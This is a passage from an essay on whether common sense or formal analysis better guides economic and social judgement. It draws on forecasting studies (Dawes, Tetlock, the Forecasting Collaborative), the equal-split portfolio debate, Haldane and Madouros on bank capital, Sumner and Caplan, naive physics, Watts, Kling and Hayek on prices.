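Choosing what to measure takes knowledge, and Dawes thought that experts are good at this but poor at combining the results. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and judged how severe each case was. Their overall judgements did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. This counts against the sceptical argument, which implies that unconscious processing should be better at combining many facts.

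In an example from bank lending, 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Using five financial ratios they had requested, they were right about 74 per cent of the firms on average. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right about 80 per cent of the time, and only nine officers did better. However, Dawes chose that ratio after the results were in, so the 80 per cent overstates how well someone choosing a ratio in advance would have done.

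Some of these rules are extremely crude. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes Dawes's study of marriage, in which 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Dawes trusted the rule, which sounds like common sense, because the couples had kept count and other researchers found the same pattern in new samples.

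### Political forecasters

Economic policy usually concerns whole countries, which are harder to forecast than students or firms because there are fewer comparable cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compiled the best-known record of such forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

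As a group, the experts in Tetlock's study did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were about as accurate outside their speciality as in it. But they clearly beat a group of undergraduates who had read short briefings, so the results do not support relying on naive first reactions. Experts who drew on several ideas and admitted doubt did better than those who tried to explain everything with one big theory.

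Overconfidence can make an informed forecaster score worse than an ignorant one. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies the more likely of two outcomes 60 per cent of the time, but always says she is 90 per cent sure. Her average squared error, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the analyst said 60 per cent, she would score 0.24, slightly better.

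Tetlock's later work shows that people can do better. His team recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. About an hour of training in probability made the volunteers more accurate, and so did working in teams. The most accurate 2 per cent, whom the team called superforecasters, kept their lead in later years. They tended to begin with how often similar events had happened, break a question into parts, and revise their estimates in small steps, which are analytical methods that need little mathematics. Most of the questions were settled within a year, so we can learn much less from the tournament about how well anyone can foresee a policy's effects after ten years.

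### Social scientists and the public

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), co-led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, compared researchers' forecasts with those of ordinary people and simple statistical methods in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received just over three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, and prejudice. Each team chose which measures to forecast for each of the next 12 months. A sample of 802 Americans received the same data and made the same kind of forecast. The statistical methods used the historical average, a straight-line trend, or a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes drawn from the past.

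The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures, and the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three statistical methods on one measure. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams had six more months of data and beat all three methods on five measures, but on political polarization they were less accurate than a straight-line projection.

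About half the teams used only theory or intuition. In the first tournament, their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's, while forecasts that used the data were. Simpler statistical models did slightly better than complex ones. Teams that had published research on a topic were slightly more accurate about it, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

The test was unusually hard because the first forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, when several measures departed sharply from their past patterns. New information helped the same teams forecast November 2020 to April 2021 with errors about a fifth smaller in autumn than in May. The scientists may also know why prejudice rises or falls without knowing when a shock will come, so poor forecasts do not show that their explanations are wrong.

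### Inflation and growth

Economists have compared forecasting methods most thoroughly for inflation. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested formal models that predict American inflation from unemployment. They compared the models with a simple rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last one. For the period after the mid-1980s, the models did no better than the rule.

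In 2007 Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei found that surveys forecast inflation more accurately than several families of models. Even the University of Michigan's survey of ordinary households came close to the professional forecasters. This is surprising, since most households think that higher interest rates raise inflation. But a person can forecast next year's inflation fairly well from current price changes. A wrong idea of what causes inflation matters most when she has to judge a policy.

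The Federal Reserve's staff combine formal models with judgement. In 2009 Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared the staff's forecasts with statistical methods that used only the data available at the time. For inflation, the staff did best, followed by methods using many economic series, then methods using past inflation alone. For economic growth, the staff were better at assessing the current state of the economy. Once Faust and Wright allowed for that, neither the staff nor the methods using many series did much better than a forecast based on past growth alone.

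All these methods can miss a sudden change. In December 2021 the median member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee expected inflation of 2.6 per cent in 2022, but it was above 5 per cent. Households in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise by nearly 5 per cent. On the slightly different measure that households know best, prices rose 6.5 per cent, so the households were closer than the committee. But they had also expected about 3 per cent through most of the 2010s, when inflation averaged less than 2 per cent, so they may have been closer in 2022 mainly because they tend to guess high. A 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasts by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, found that they had become much less accurate, but that other central banks had done about as badly.

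### Bias and variance

A simple rule can beat a detailed model even when the detailed model describes the world more accurately. Statisticians explain this by splitting a method's error in two. Bias is the error that remains on average, however much luck varies from one set of data to another. Variance is the amount by which the method's answer changes when it happens to receive different data. If we leave out the part of the outcome that nobody could predict, the expected squared error is:

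Error = bias² + variance

Suppose five towns have true long-run growth rates of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 per cent a year. Luck typically moves a town's growth in any year 2 points away from its true rate, independently of the other towns. A detailed forecaster predicts each town's growth from its own past average. Her forecasts are unbiased, but with ten years of data their variance is 2² ÷ 10 = 0.40.

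A simpler forecaster uses the average of all five towns for every town. The towns differ, so his forecasts are biased, and the squared bias averages 0.08. But his average uses fifty observations, so its variance is only 2² ÷ 50 = 0.08. His total error is 0.16, less than half of hers.

| Years of data | Error using each town's own average | Error using one average for all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
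| 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The detailed forecaster does badly with a short run of data because she fits the noise. If a town had two lucky years in the past ten, she treats the luck as part of its true growth rate and expects it to continue. She becomes more accurate than the simple forecaster only after 40 years of data, and only if the towns' true growth rates have not changed over that period.

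Collins makes the same point in *Model complexity* about Dawes's equal weights, which are biased but give stable answers. Haldane and Madouros, whose work on banks is discussed below, demonstrated the effect with share prices that a computer generated from a known formula. They forecast how much the prices would vary using several formulas, including the true one, whose numbers they had to estimate from the data. With less than about two years of daily prices, a simple formula forecast better than the true one. The true formula needed more than 100,000 days of prices, or about 400 years, to overtake it.

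### Splitting money equally

In 1952, Harry Markowitz published a method for choosing investments with the best balance of return and risk. An investor estimates each asset's average return, how much its return varies, and how closely the assets move together, then calculates the ideal share of each. She could instead put the same amount into everything. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models of the ideal portfolio on seven sets of data and found that none was consistently better than the equal split.

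An example in their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how the calculation can go wrong. Two assets each return 8 per cent a year on average, vary equally, and have a correlation of 0.99. The ideal portfolio is half of each. Now suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. For two assets that vary equally, the ideal amounts are in the proportion:

First asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

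Second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, so the first asset's share is 1.08 ÷ 0.17, or 635 per cent, and the second's is −535 per cent. For every $100 she has, she should borrow $535 worth of the second asset, sell it, and put $635 into the first. She takes this gamble because of an error of one percentage point. Yet if returns typically vary by 20 points a year, an average of ten years of data will usually be wrong by about 6 points (20 ÷ √10).

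DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors normally use 60 or 120 months. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived almost the same numbers from theory by assuming that the equal split achieves 85 per cent of the highest possible ratio of return to risk. They also showed that if one common influence drives all the assets and the remaining risks cancel out, the equal split approaches the ideal portfolio as the number of assets grows.

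Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argue in *In Defense of Optimization* that the equal split looks good only because the optimized portfolios it was compared with relied on returns estimated from short recent samples, which were often implausible. When they used longer samples, the optimized portfolios usually did better than the equal split. They repeated their case in a 2025 article for State Street, which sells investment services. Collins argues in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research is less clear-cut than the popular story that investors must wait 500 years for optimization to do better. DeMiguel and colleagues offered the equal split as a benchmark and did not recommend it as a strategy.

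The latest replication, *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024), extended the data to 2023 and supports parts of both positions. More strategies now beat the equal split on some data sets, but none did on all six. One method that pulls extreme estimates back towards an average earned more than twice as much for its risk as the equal split on one data set, and less than a third as much on another. To benefit from this method, an investor would have needed to know in advance which kind of market she was in.

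### The dog and the frisbee

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argue that complex rules may suit an uncertain financial system worse than simple ones. Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, wrote this speech on bank regulation with the economist Vasileios Madouros. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without using physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant.

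Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The simplest measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. A bank with assets of 100 billion and capital of 4 billion has a ratio of 4 per cent. The international rules agreed in Basel instead count safer assets at a smaller share of their value. If half the bank's assets count at 20 per cent of their value and the other half at 50 per cent, they count as 35 billion, and the ratio rises to 11.4 per cent. Large banks could estimate these percentages with their own models. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the second, in 2004, was 347.

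Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived, but the leverage ratio was 1.2 percentage points lower in the banks that failed, a statistically significant difference.

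The result reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio predicted their failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. Another possible explanation is that American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which gave them a reason to buy riskier assets because the leverage ratio treats all assets alike.

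If that second explanation is right, a regulator who relies on the leverage ratio will make it less informative, much as the Lucas critique would predict. In the wider debate, as the blogger and law professor James Kwak (2012) describes it, supporters of simple rules think they are easier to monitor and harder to game, while supporters of complex rules think a complicated world needs them. The evidence from large banks comes from a single crisis, so it cannot settle how banks would behave under a different rule. A simple ratio also would not have caught every failure since. Silicon Valley Bank met both kinds of requirement before it collapsed in March 2023, because neither counted most of the losses on its long-term bonds.

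José De Gregorio, a former governor of Chile's central bank, found the case for simple rules persuasive in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). But Haldane did not want to rely on rules alone. According to Rehm's *U.K.'s Haldane*, he was offering banks simpler rules and lighter oversight in return for structural changes to the banking system.

Most people would not find the simple rule in this case obvious. A person with no training would probably think that a bank with risky loans needs more capital than a bank with safe ones, as the complex rules assume. Only a comparison of banks' records could show that ignoring these differences in risk sometimes works better. Burgess's points and Dawes's equal weights also depended on records, and on someone who knew which facts to record. "Cut imports to save jobs" is at least as simple as any of these rules, but its simplicity is no reason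 to trust it.

### When detailed models win

With enough data, a complex model can forecast better than a simple average. Haldane and Madouros modelled bank failure using five kinds of indicator, such as earnings and overdue loans. When they estimated the model from 100 banks, it predicted failures among other banks worse than the average failure rate did. With 1,000 banks, it beat the average, but a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank held still did better. They don't say how someone would have known beforehand to pick that measure.

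Detailed analysis helps most when there are many similar cases to learn from. In a 2020 competition to predict sales at Walmart, the American retailer, the winning machine-learning model learned from tens of thousands of sales records at once and was over 20 per cent more accurate than the best standard method. Forecasters have far fewer comparable cases for banking crises than for daily milk sales, because a country rarely has a crisis and each one takes place under different laws.

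Whether optimizing a portfolio helps also depends on the problem. DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimized portfolios to beat an equal split when records are long, assets are few, and the ideal portfolio is much better than an equal split. Yuan and Zhou found that combining the two approaches beat an equal split alone when the number of assets was small compared with the number of months. With many assets, they could improve on the equal split by adding strategies that had already proved profitable, but they warn that these profits may not last.

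Statistical rules need past cases, so they can't forecast the effects of a new policy, such as a tax that no country has tried. Giving equal odds to success and failure doesn't help a finance minister either. A formal model can at least show what would follow if firms and households responded in a stated way, as the cobweb equations did for barley and onions. Its forecast may be poor, but the minister can see which assumption about people's responses matters most and look for evidence on it.

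Goodwin (2009), in *Common sense and hard decision analysis*, gives four possible reasons why a model's advice can seem plainly wrong to the person who asked for it. Common sense is vague where a model is precise, and a model's basic rules may conflict with common sense. The analyst may have misrepresented the problem, for example by misunderstanding what a manager said about her priorities. Or common sense may lead to a worse decision. A manager who overrules the model without checking, or who always follows it, will not find out which reason applies.

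## Is common sense a better guide to society than to physics and engineering?

Most people will walk across a footbridge that looks too thin if an engineer has calculated that it will hold, but many trust their own judgement over an economist's calculation that a tariff will reduce employment. Some defend this by saying that we know more about other people than about steel. Others say that economists' analysis is less reliable than engineers'.

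Both claims could be true without justifying the conclusion. Here are some invented figures for how often each approach gives the right answer.

| | Common sense | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and engineering | 40% | 95% |
| Society | 55% | 65% |

In this example, common sense works better for society than for physics (55 per cent against 40), and it trails analysis by much less (10 points for society, 55 for physics). Analysis is still the better guide to a social question. To show that common sense is the better guide to society, its defenders have to compare it with analysis of society, so its failures in physics are irrelevant.

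### Sumner, Caplan and quantum mechanics

In a 2014 Econlib post, part of an exchange with Bryan Caplan, Scott Sumner argued that economists and non-economists alike underestimate how strongly people respond to taxes, wages and prices. He thought this was because the people around them don't seem very rational. He advised readers never to dismiss an economic theory because its assumptions about behaviour sound implausible, since quantum mechanics also sounds implausible but is true.

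In his first reply, on Econlib (2014), Caplan argued that all reasoning rests on common sense, so anyone who rejects a common-sense claim needs a stronger one to justify doing so. He added that if common sense were almost useless, Sumner would gain nothing by showing his students that Ricardian equivalence agrees with it. In his view, even quantum mechanics rests on the common-sense belief that repeated careful observation reveals the world as it is.

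In his second reply, also on Econlib (2014), he argued that quantum mechanics describes things completely outside ordinary experience, so its strangeness is no evidence about claims within ordinary experience. In the comments, one reader doubted that efficient markets or the effects of high tax rates fall within ordinary experience. Another pointed out that standing still is an ordinary experience, although the ground is moving at up to 1,000 miles an hour as the Earth turns.

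After Sumner narrowed his target to people's initial instincts, he and Caplan differed mainly about theories that seem implausible even after reflection. Caplan thinks an economist should show that the conflict with common sense is an illusion, and that doing so is easy. Sumner would keep a theory that fits the evidence, whether or not anyone can make it sound plausible.

Sumner's explanation of unemployment after 2008 tests this difference. He blamed much of the unemployment on wages that did not fall when spending did. As evidence he cited the economist George Selgin's university, which had given no pay rises for five years running. If a rise of exactly zero were a one-in-ten coincidence each year, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000. More likely, the university would have cut pay in some of those years if staff had not resented a lower number on the pay slip. Economists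 call this attention to the number, instead of what the money will buy, money illusion. Sumner called it bizarre to put into a model, but kept it because of the evidence. Caplan, who quotes the argument at length in an earlier post, *Sumner's Common Sense*, thought it was a fine piece of common sense.

So they can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to call the reasoning. Caplan uses "common sense" so broadly that it includes good economic analysis. This protects his claim but makes it less useful to a voter who wants to know whether to trust her first reaction. The economist David Glasner had made a related objection a few months earlier in *Memo to Tom Sargent* (2014). Thomas Sargent, who later won the Nobel prize, had told graduates at Berkeley that economics is "organized common sense". Glasner replied that we first have to train our common sense to perceive reality,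 or we would still think the Earth was flat.

### Mistakes about falling and curving objects

Caplan's second reply assumes that common sense is sound within ordinary experience. Moving objects are a good test, because everyone has seen them since birth. In a study reported in 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and two colleagues showed 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw what each ball would do once nothing forced it to curve. The correct path is always a straight line. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33 per cent drew the wrong path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, although 32 of the 47 had taken at least one physics course. Some people who make this mistake explain that the ball picks up a tendency to curve while it is inside the tube, an idea that resembles a medieval theory of motion.

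Many people also expect an object they drop while walking to fall straight down. In fact it keeps moving forward at the walker's speed. Keys dropped from a height of one metre take about 0.45 seconds to fall, so if the walker is moving at 1.5 metres a second, they land nearly 70 centimetres ahead of where she let go. She has probably dropped things while walking many times without noticing this, because they landed near her feet.

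Yet people can catch a ball. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested both abilities on the same problem. Students watched a ball swing from a cord on a screen. In one task, a knife cut the cord at a set point, and they had to move a bucket to where the ball would land. In the other, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's fall, so they had to predict it. Finally, they drew on paper the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at each of four points in its swing.

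The students' buckets and cuts closely matched a computer model that used Newton's laws and allowed for some uncertainty about what the students saw. The model fit 24 of the 32 students better than any of the mistaken theories did. But only 7 of the 32 drew paths that were roughly right, and the mistakes in the drawings varied from student to student. A student's drawings didn't reliably predict where that student put the bucket. In a second experiment, watching the pendulum move before drawing did not lead people to use better physical principles.

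Common sense about physics works well when people have to act on their prediction of a ball's fall, but poorly when they have to state or draw the rule. Economic common sense seems to divide in a similar way. Sumner's students said they were saving more because they doubted the government's promises, yet they rejected the theory that describes such behaviour. A tenant who moves to a cheaper district responds sensibly to rents, whether or not she can say what would happen to them if builders put up another 10,000 flats. Judging a policy is more like drawing the ball's path than catching it, because people have to describe how a system works and don't soon find out whether they were right.

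### Why social questions seem easier than rocket science

Social Science Space's *The human paradox that is common sense* (2011) summarizes Duncan Watts's explanation for why people treat social questions as easier than rocket science. People can use common sense to explain a behaviour and equally well to explain its opposite. Someone who doesn't understand rockets knows they can't explain a failed launch, but they can think of a reason for a failed company in seconds.

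In a 1949 review of a large study of American soldiers, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld showed that common sense can explain both a finding and its opposite. He listed several supposed findings that would strike readers as obvious, including that men from the countryside were in better spirits in the army than men from cities. Readers could easily see why, since country people were used to hardship. Lazarsfeld then revealed that the study had found the opposite, which also makes sense because city men were more used to crowds and to taking orders.

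Watts (2014), in *Common sense and sociological explanations*, criticises his fellow sociologists for relying on common sense too. In everyday life we explain what people do by their intentions, beliefs, circumstances and opportunities. This works well face to face, where we soon find out if we are wrong. Sociologists explain firms and nations the same way, and tend to accept an explanation because it makes the behaviour understandable. Watts argues that such an explanation may not identify the cause. He would judge explanations by their predictions instead, though he expects those that pass this test to be less satisfying.

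Crowds show how an understandable explanation can be wrong. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled people who join in only when enough others have done so. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. One withdraws his money at the first rumour, another after seeing 1 person withdraw, another after seeing 2, and so on up to 99. One rumour will empty the bank. Now suppose the next town is the same, except that the depositor who needed to see 1 withdrawal needs to see 2. After the first withdrawal nobody follows, and the bank survives. The average depositor needs to see 49.5 withdrawals in the first town and 49.51 in the second. A reporter who visited both towns would probably conclude that people in the first were more nervous, though only one depositor differs.

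Watts and his colleagues Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds found something similar in an experiment published in 2006. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers placed many visitors in eight separate groups, where each person could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, but first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. In the real world people see only one outcome, and they explain the winning song's success by its qualities.

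J. K. Rowling published a crime novel under a false name. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, it got strong reviews but sold fewer than 1,500 copies. When readers learned she had written it, it went to the top of the bestseller lists. The writing had not changed, so its quality alone could not explain the sales.

### What people know about other people

Even so, we know something about people that we could never know about electrons, because we are people ourselves. In a 2017 reply to Watts, the sociologists Turco and Zuckerman accept that a physicist gains nothing by imagining life as an electron. But they think that imagining oneself in someone else's position helps sociologists find causes, and they offer Granovetter's model as an example. In that model, people join something once enough others have joined. In a rival model, they also lose interest when too many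 have. The mathematics doesn't show which model fits a particular case, but we can often tell by thinking briefly about the people involved. A protester is glad of every extra marcher, while a fan of an obscure band may lose interest when everyone else likes it.

Their best example comes from experiments on group loyalty. Researchers put people into groups for trivial reasons, such as preferring the painter Klee to Kandinsky, and people then favoured members of their own group. Psychologists had long treated this as a basic bias that needed no explanation. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues considered how the situation looked to the participants. They all knew only who belonged to which group, so each could reasonably expect the others to cooperate within groups. If so, the favouritism should disappear when people knew their own group but knew that the others didn't know it. The researchers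 tested this, and it did disappear.

In this case sympathy with the people involved suggested an idea, and an experiment then tested it. Watts had already accepted that sympathy could be a source of plausible ideas, and he replied to his critics that they disagreed with him less than they thought. Turco and Zuckerman also suggest that requiring theories to be plausible protects against flukes. If a researcher tests 100 worthless theories, about five will pass the usual statistical test by luck, and some of those five will fail if they must also make sense as human behaviour. Lazarsfeld's example of the soldiers suggests that this check is fairly weak, because people can make sense of almost anything.

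Knowing oneself can also mislead. Sumner (2009), in *Why is economics so counterintuitive?*, admits that he pays little attention to grocery prices and would conclude from his own habits that other shoppers don't either. He also describes a heavy smoker who held strong views about cigarette taxes and addiction. Sumner later learned that the man's wife had stopped smoking after they married because the family couldn't afford two smokers. Even a drug addict has to respond to prices. If he spends his whole income of $100 a week on a drug, he can buy ten doses at $10 but only five at $20.

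The smoker's mistake was to consult his own feelings and overlook what his wife had done. Watching other people over a lifetime therefore supports Caplan's side better than introspection does, and it sometimes reveals things that a neat theory leaves out. Sumner complains that his students expect firms to pass on higher costs but not lower ones. He calls this a logical error, since a firm that gains by raising its price when costs rise should also gain by lowering it when they fall.

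But the students had noticed something real. In *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall* (2000), the economist Sam Peltzman studied many consumer and producer goods and found that prices responded faster to rising costs than to falling ones in more than two-thirds of the markets. On average, the initial response to a cost increase was at least twice the response to a decrease, and the difference lasted at least five months. Sumner is right that prices eventually come down, which his students did not expect, but the students were closer to the truth about the first few months.

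### How much common sense do people share?

Caplan's defence also assumes that common sense usually has one answer. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how far people agree. They collected 4,407 claims, from proverbs to plain facts, and recruited 2,046 people online. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would.

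Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, explain how a claim gets its score. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree. The first score measures consensus and runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The second measures awareness, which is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view. The final score is the square root of the two multiplied together:

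Consensus: 2 × (19 ÷ 22) − 1 = 0.73

Awareness: 21 ÷ 22 = 0.95

Score: √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83

"Eighty percent of success is showing up" had a much lower consensus score. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, which gives 0.14 by the same formula.

Claims about the physical world scored higher than claims about social life, and claims that other raters had classed as facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. According to Knowledge at Wharton, age, education and political leaning made no significant difference in the original study to how closely a person's answers matched everyone else's, but people who were good at reading others' thoughts matched more closely. The larger the group, the fewer beliefs all its members shared. CSSLab's *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, from the researchers' own laboratory, reports that people estimated almost perfectly how many others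 shared beliefs on technical topics but overestimated how many shared religious beliefs.

These scores measure agreement, and people can agree on something false, as most households do about interest rates and inflation. The higher score for physical claims also comes from claims such as "A grain of sand is very small", which are easier to judge than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. But when someone says that a social policy is just common sense, the results give us reason to ask who shares that view, because if people disagree about what is obvious, at least some of them are wrong.

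### Why engineers can rely on analysis

Engineers owe much of their success to conditions that economists seldom have. In a laboratory, engineers can stretch a steel cable while keeping everything else constant, and the same kind of cable will behave in much the same way on a bridge. They can also repeat the test until they know how much the results vary.

Safety margins then make up for what engineers don't know. Suppose that 30 samples of a cable break at loads of between 9 and 11 tonnes, and the cable has to carry 2 tonnes. Even the weakest sample could hold four and a half times that load, so the engineer could underestimate the weight of the traffic by a factor of four and the cable would still hold. Her analysis only has to be accurate enough for the margin to cover the error.

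Safety margins are harder to use in economic policy than in engineering, because errors in both directions can do serious harm. A cable that is far too strong just costs more, but a central bank that sets interest rates far too high to guard against inflation will put people out of work. Economists can use margins when the danger is mostly on one side. For example, regulators require banks to hold more capital than they are likely to need, although holding it has costs too.

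Engineers have failed when they lacked these conditions without realizing it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for a feedback loop in which the deck's movement changed how the wind pushed on it, which made it move more. Engineers later tested models of bridges in wind tunnels to find such problems before construction.

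Nobody can test a tax on a small model of a country. Kling's *Do We Need ESSP?* borrows the term "causal density" from the writer James Manzi for the number of causes and feedback loops at work in a society. If 20 conditions, each present or absent, affect whether an economy falls into recession, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. The United States had 12 recessions between 1946 and 2020. Economists have to assume that most combinations don't matter, and they have too little data to test that assumption.

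These obstacles depend more on the question than on the subject. An online shop can test two prices by showing each to half its visitors, much as a laboratory compares two cables. Weather forecasters know the physics of air very well, but they can't isolate a storm or predict its path a month ahead. Analysis of a social question, such as what a shop should charge, may therefore be more reliable than analysis of a physical one, such as next month's weather.

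### When to distrust a clever argument

The best argument for trusting common sense over analysis about society is that the analysis is hard to test. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to be right, and its conclusion fails if any step is wrong. The argument has only a 33 per cent chance of holding up (0.8⁵). If researchers can test each step until it is 99 per cent certain, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Physicists can follow long arguments to strange conclusions because they can check the steps along the way. An economist who reaches a strange conclusion through five untested steps should expect people to doubt it, however sound each step seems.

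It does not follow that common sense is right. One commenter on Caplan's first reply had two common-sense thoughts about the minimum wage. The first was that people are better off if their employers pay them more. He then thought that some people's work may be worth less to an employer than the minimum wage, so they would lose their jobs. Both thoughts are reasonable, and the second is also the standard supply and demand argument, which most economists accepted until the 1990s.

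When New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger tested the argument that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had kept the old wage, and found no sign that the rise had reduced it. Someone who looked only at New Jersey would have missed the recession that was affecting restaurants in both states. Economists still argue about the study's data and about larger increases, but it showed how weak a plausible, untested argument can be, and the evidence against the argument came from a survey rather than from common sense.

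An observation can deserve more trust than a theory if it comes with a comparison. Without one, an observation such as new flats going up in a district where rents are rising usually comes with an untested assumption about what caused what. Households could compare an oil shock with the months before it, which may be why they judged the effects of oil shocks better than those of interest rates.

### Is society too complex for both?

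Kling defends a third position, which he calls Epistemological Skepticism about Social Phenomena, or ESSP. He believes that economies and cultures are too complex to understand fully through either common sense or science. His father, Merle Kling, expressed this idea in his first iron law of social science: "Sometimes it's this way and sometimes it's that way." Kling expects researchers to find patterns that hold in most cases under particular conditions, but not reliable general laws like those of physics.

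He takes much of this from Watts, including the idea that scientific-looking theories often contain disguised common sense. His main example is Keynesian economics, which holds that governments can reduce unemployment by raising total spending. This seems obvious because a firm with more customers hires more workers. That is a fair warning about reasoning from one firm to a whole economy. But opponents usually argue that a government in a recession should cut its spending as a family in debt would, which is also reasoning from a small case to a large one. Finding common sense in a theory doesn't show whether the theory is false.

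Kling's position is convincing if it means that nobody understands an economy completely. The claim that nobody understands it at all would be much harder to defend, and Kling doesn't go that far, since he accepts that some findings hold under particular conditions. Experts came close to published estimates of the effects of interest rates, and trained volunteers beat other forecasters for years. These successes are modest compared with landing a spacecraft, but first reactions have achieved less on the same kinds of question.

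Kling hopes more scepticism will reduce enthusiasm for ambitious government schemes, though he accepts that a sceptic need not oppose government intervention. The same doubts apply to ambitious schemes for ending intervention. For example, the United States has insured bank deposits since the 1930s, and nobody can be sure what depositors would do if it stopped.

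## How can people act well in an economy that nobody fully understands?

Shops order next month's stock and governments insure bank deposits without knowing everything that will follow. They manage partly because they draw on more than one person's reasoning. Prices combine knowledge from many people, formal models help people trace consequences they would otherwise miss, and trial and error reveals effects that nobody foresaw.

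### What a price tells people

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that no planner could collect the facts needed to run an economy well, because the most useful ones are scattered and soon go out of date. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to group things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may matter a great deal to someone deciding how to use the things.

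Greater mental capacity would not help a planner who never receives these facts. Intuition has the same problem. A person's brain may process millions of bits a second, but they all come from what she has sensed, and she has not been inside the other factories.

Hayek argued that people can learn what they need to know from prices and do without the rest. Suppose a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises. A cannery manager needs to know only that tin now costs more compared with other materials, so she moves some of her products into glass jars. The price of glass rises a little, and other people economize on glass. Before long, thousands of people who have never heard of the mine are using less tin. Hayek accepted that such adjustments are never perfect, and that prices work less well when they are slow to change.

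Prices also suit conscious thought, which can process only a little information at a time. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, calculated how much information the price of a cup of coffee conveys if it changes once a year. On a day when the price stays the same, the customer receives about 0.004 of a bit. On the day it changes, she receives about 12 bits, roughly what an advanced typist processes in a second.

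A price leaves out any cost that the seller doesn't have to pay. If a smelter poisons a river and no law makes its owners pay for the damage, tin sells for less than its full cost. Prices also reflect only the wants of people who have money to spend.

### Could computers replace prices?

Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Cottrell, an economist, support a planned economy, and they think Hayek asked the wrong question. Nobody proposed that one person should do the planning. Planning offices keep their information in ledgers and computers, just as large firms do. By the 1970s American Airlines was tracking seats on its flights in a central booking system, although Hayek thought nobody could centralize this kind of passing local fact. Knowledge too local to send anywhere, such as which worker is the most reliable, can stay in the factory and help it meet its target.

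They also argue that the cannery owner has to find out why the price of tin rose, because the right response may differ even when the price is the same. If the miners are on strike, she should use up her stocks and wait, but if the ore is running out, she should redesign her packaging.

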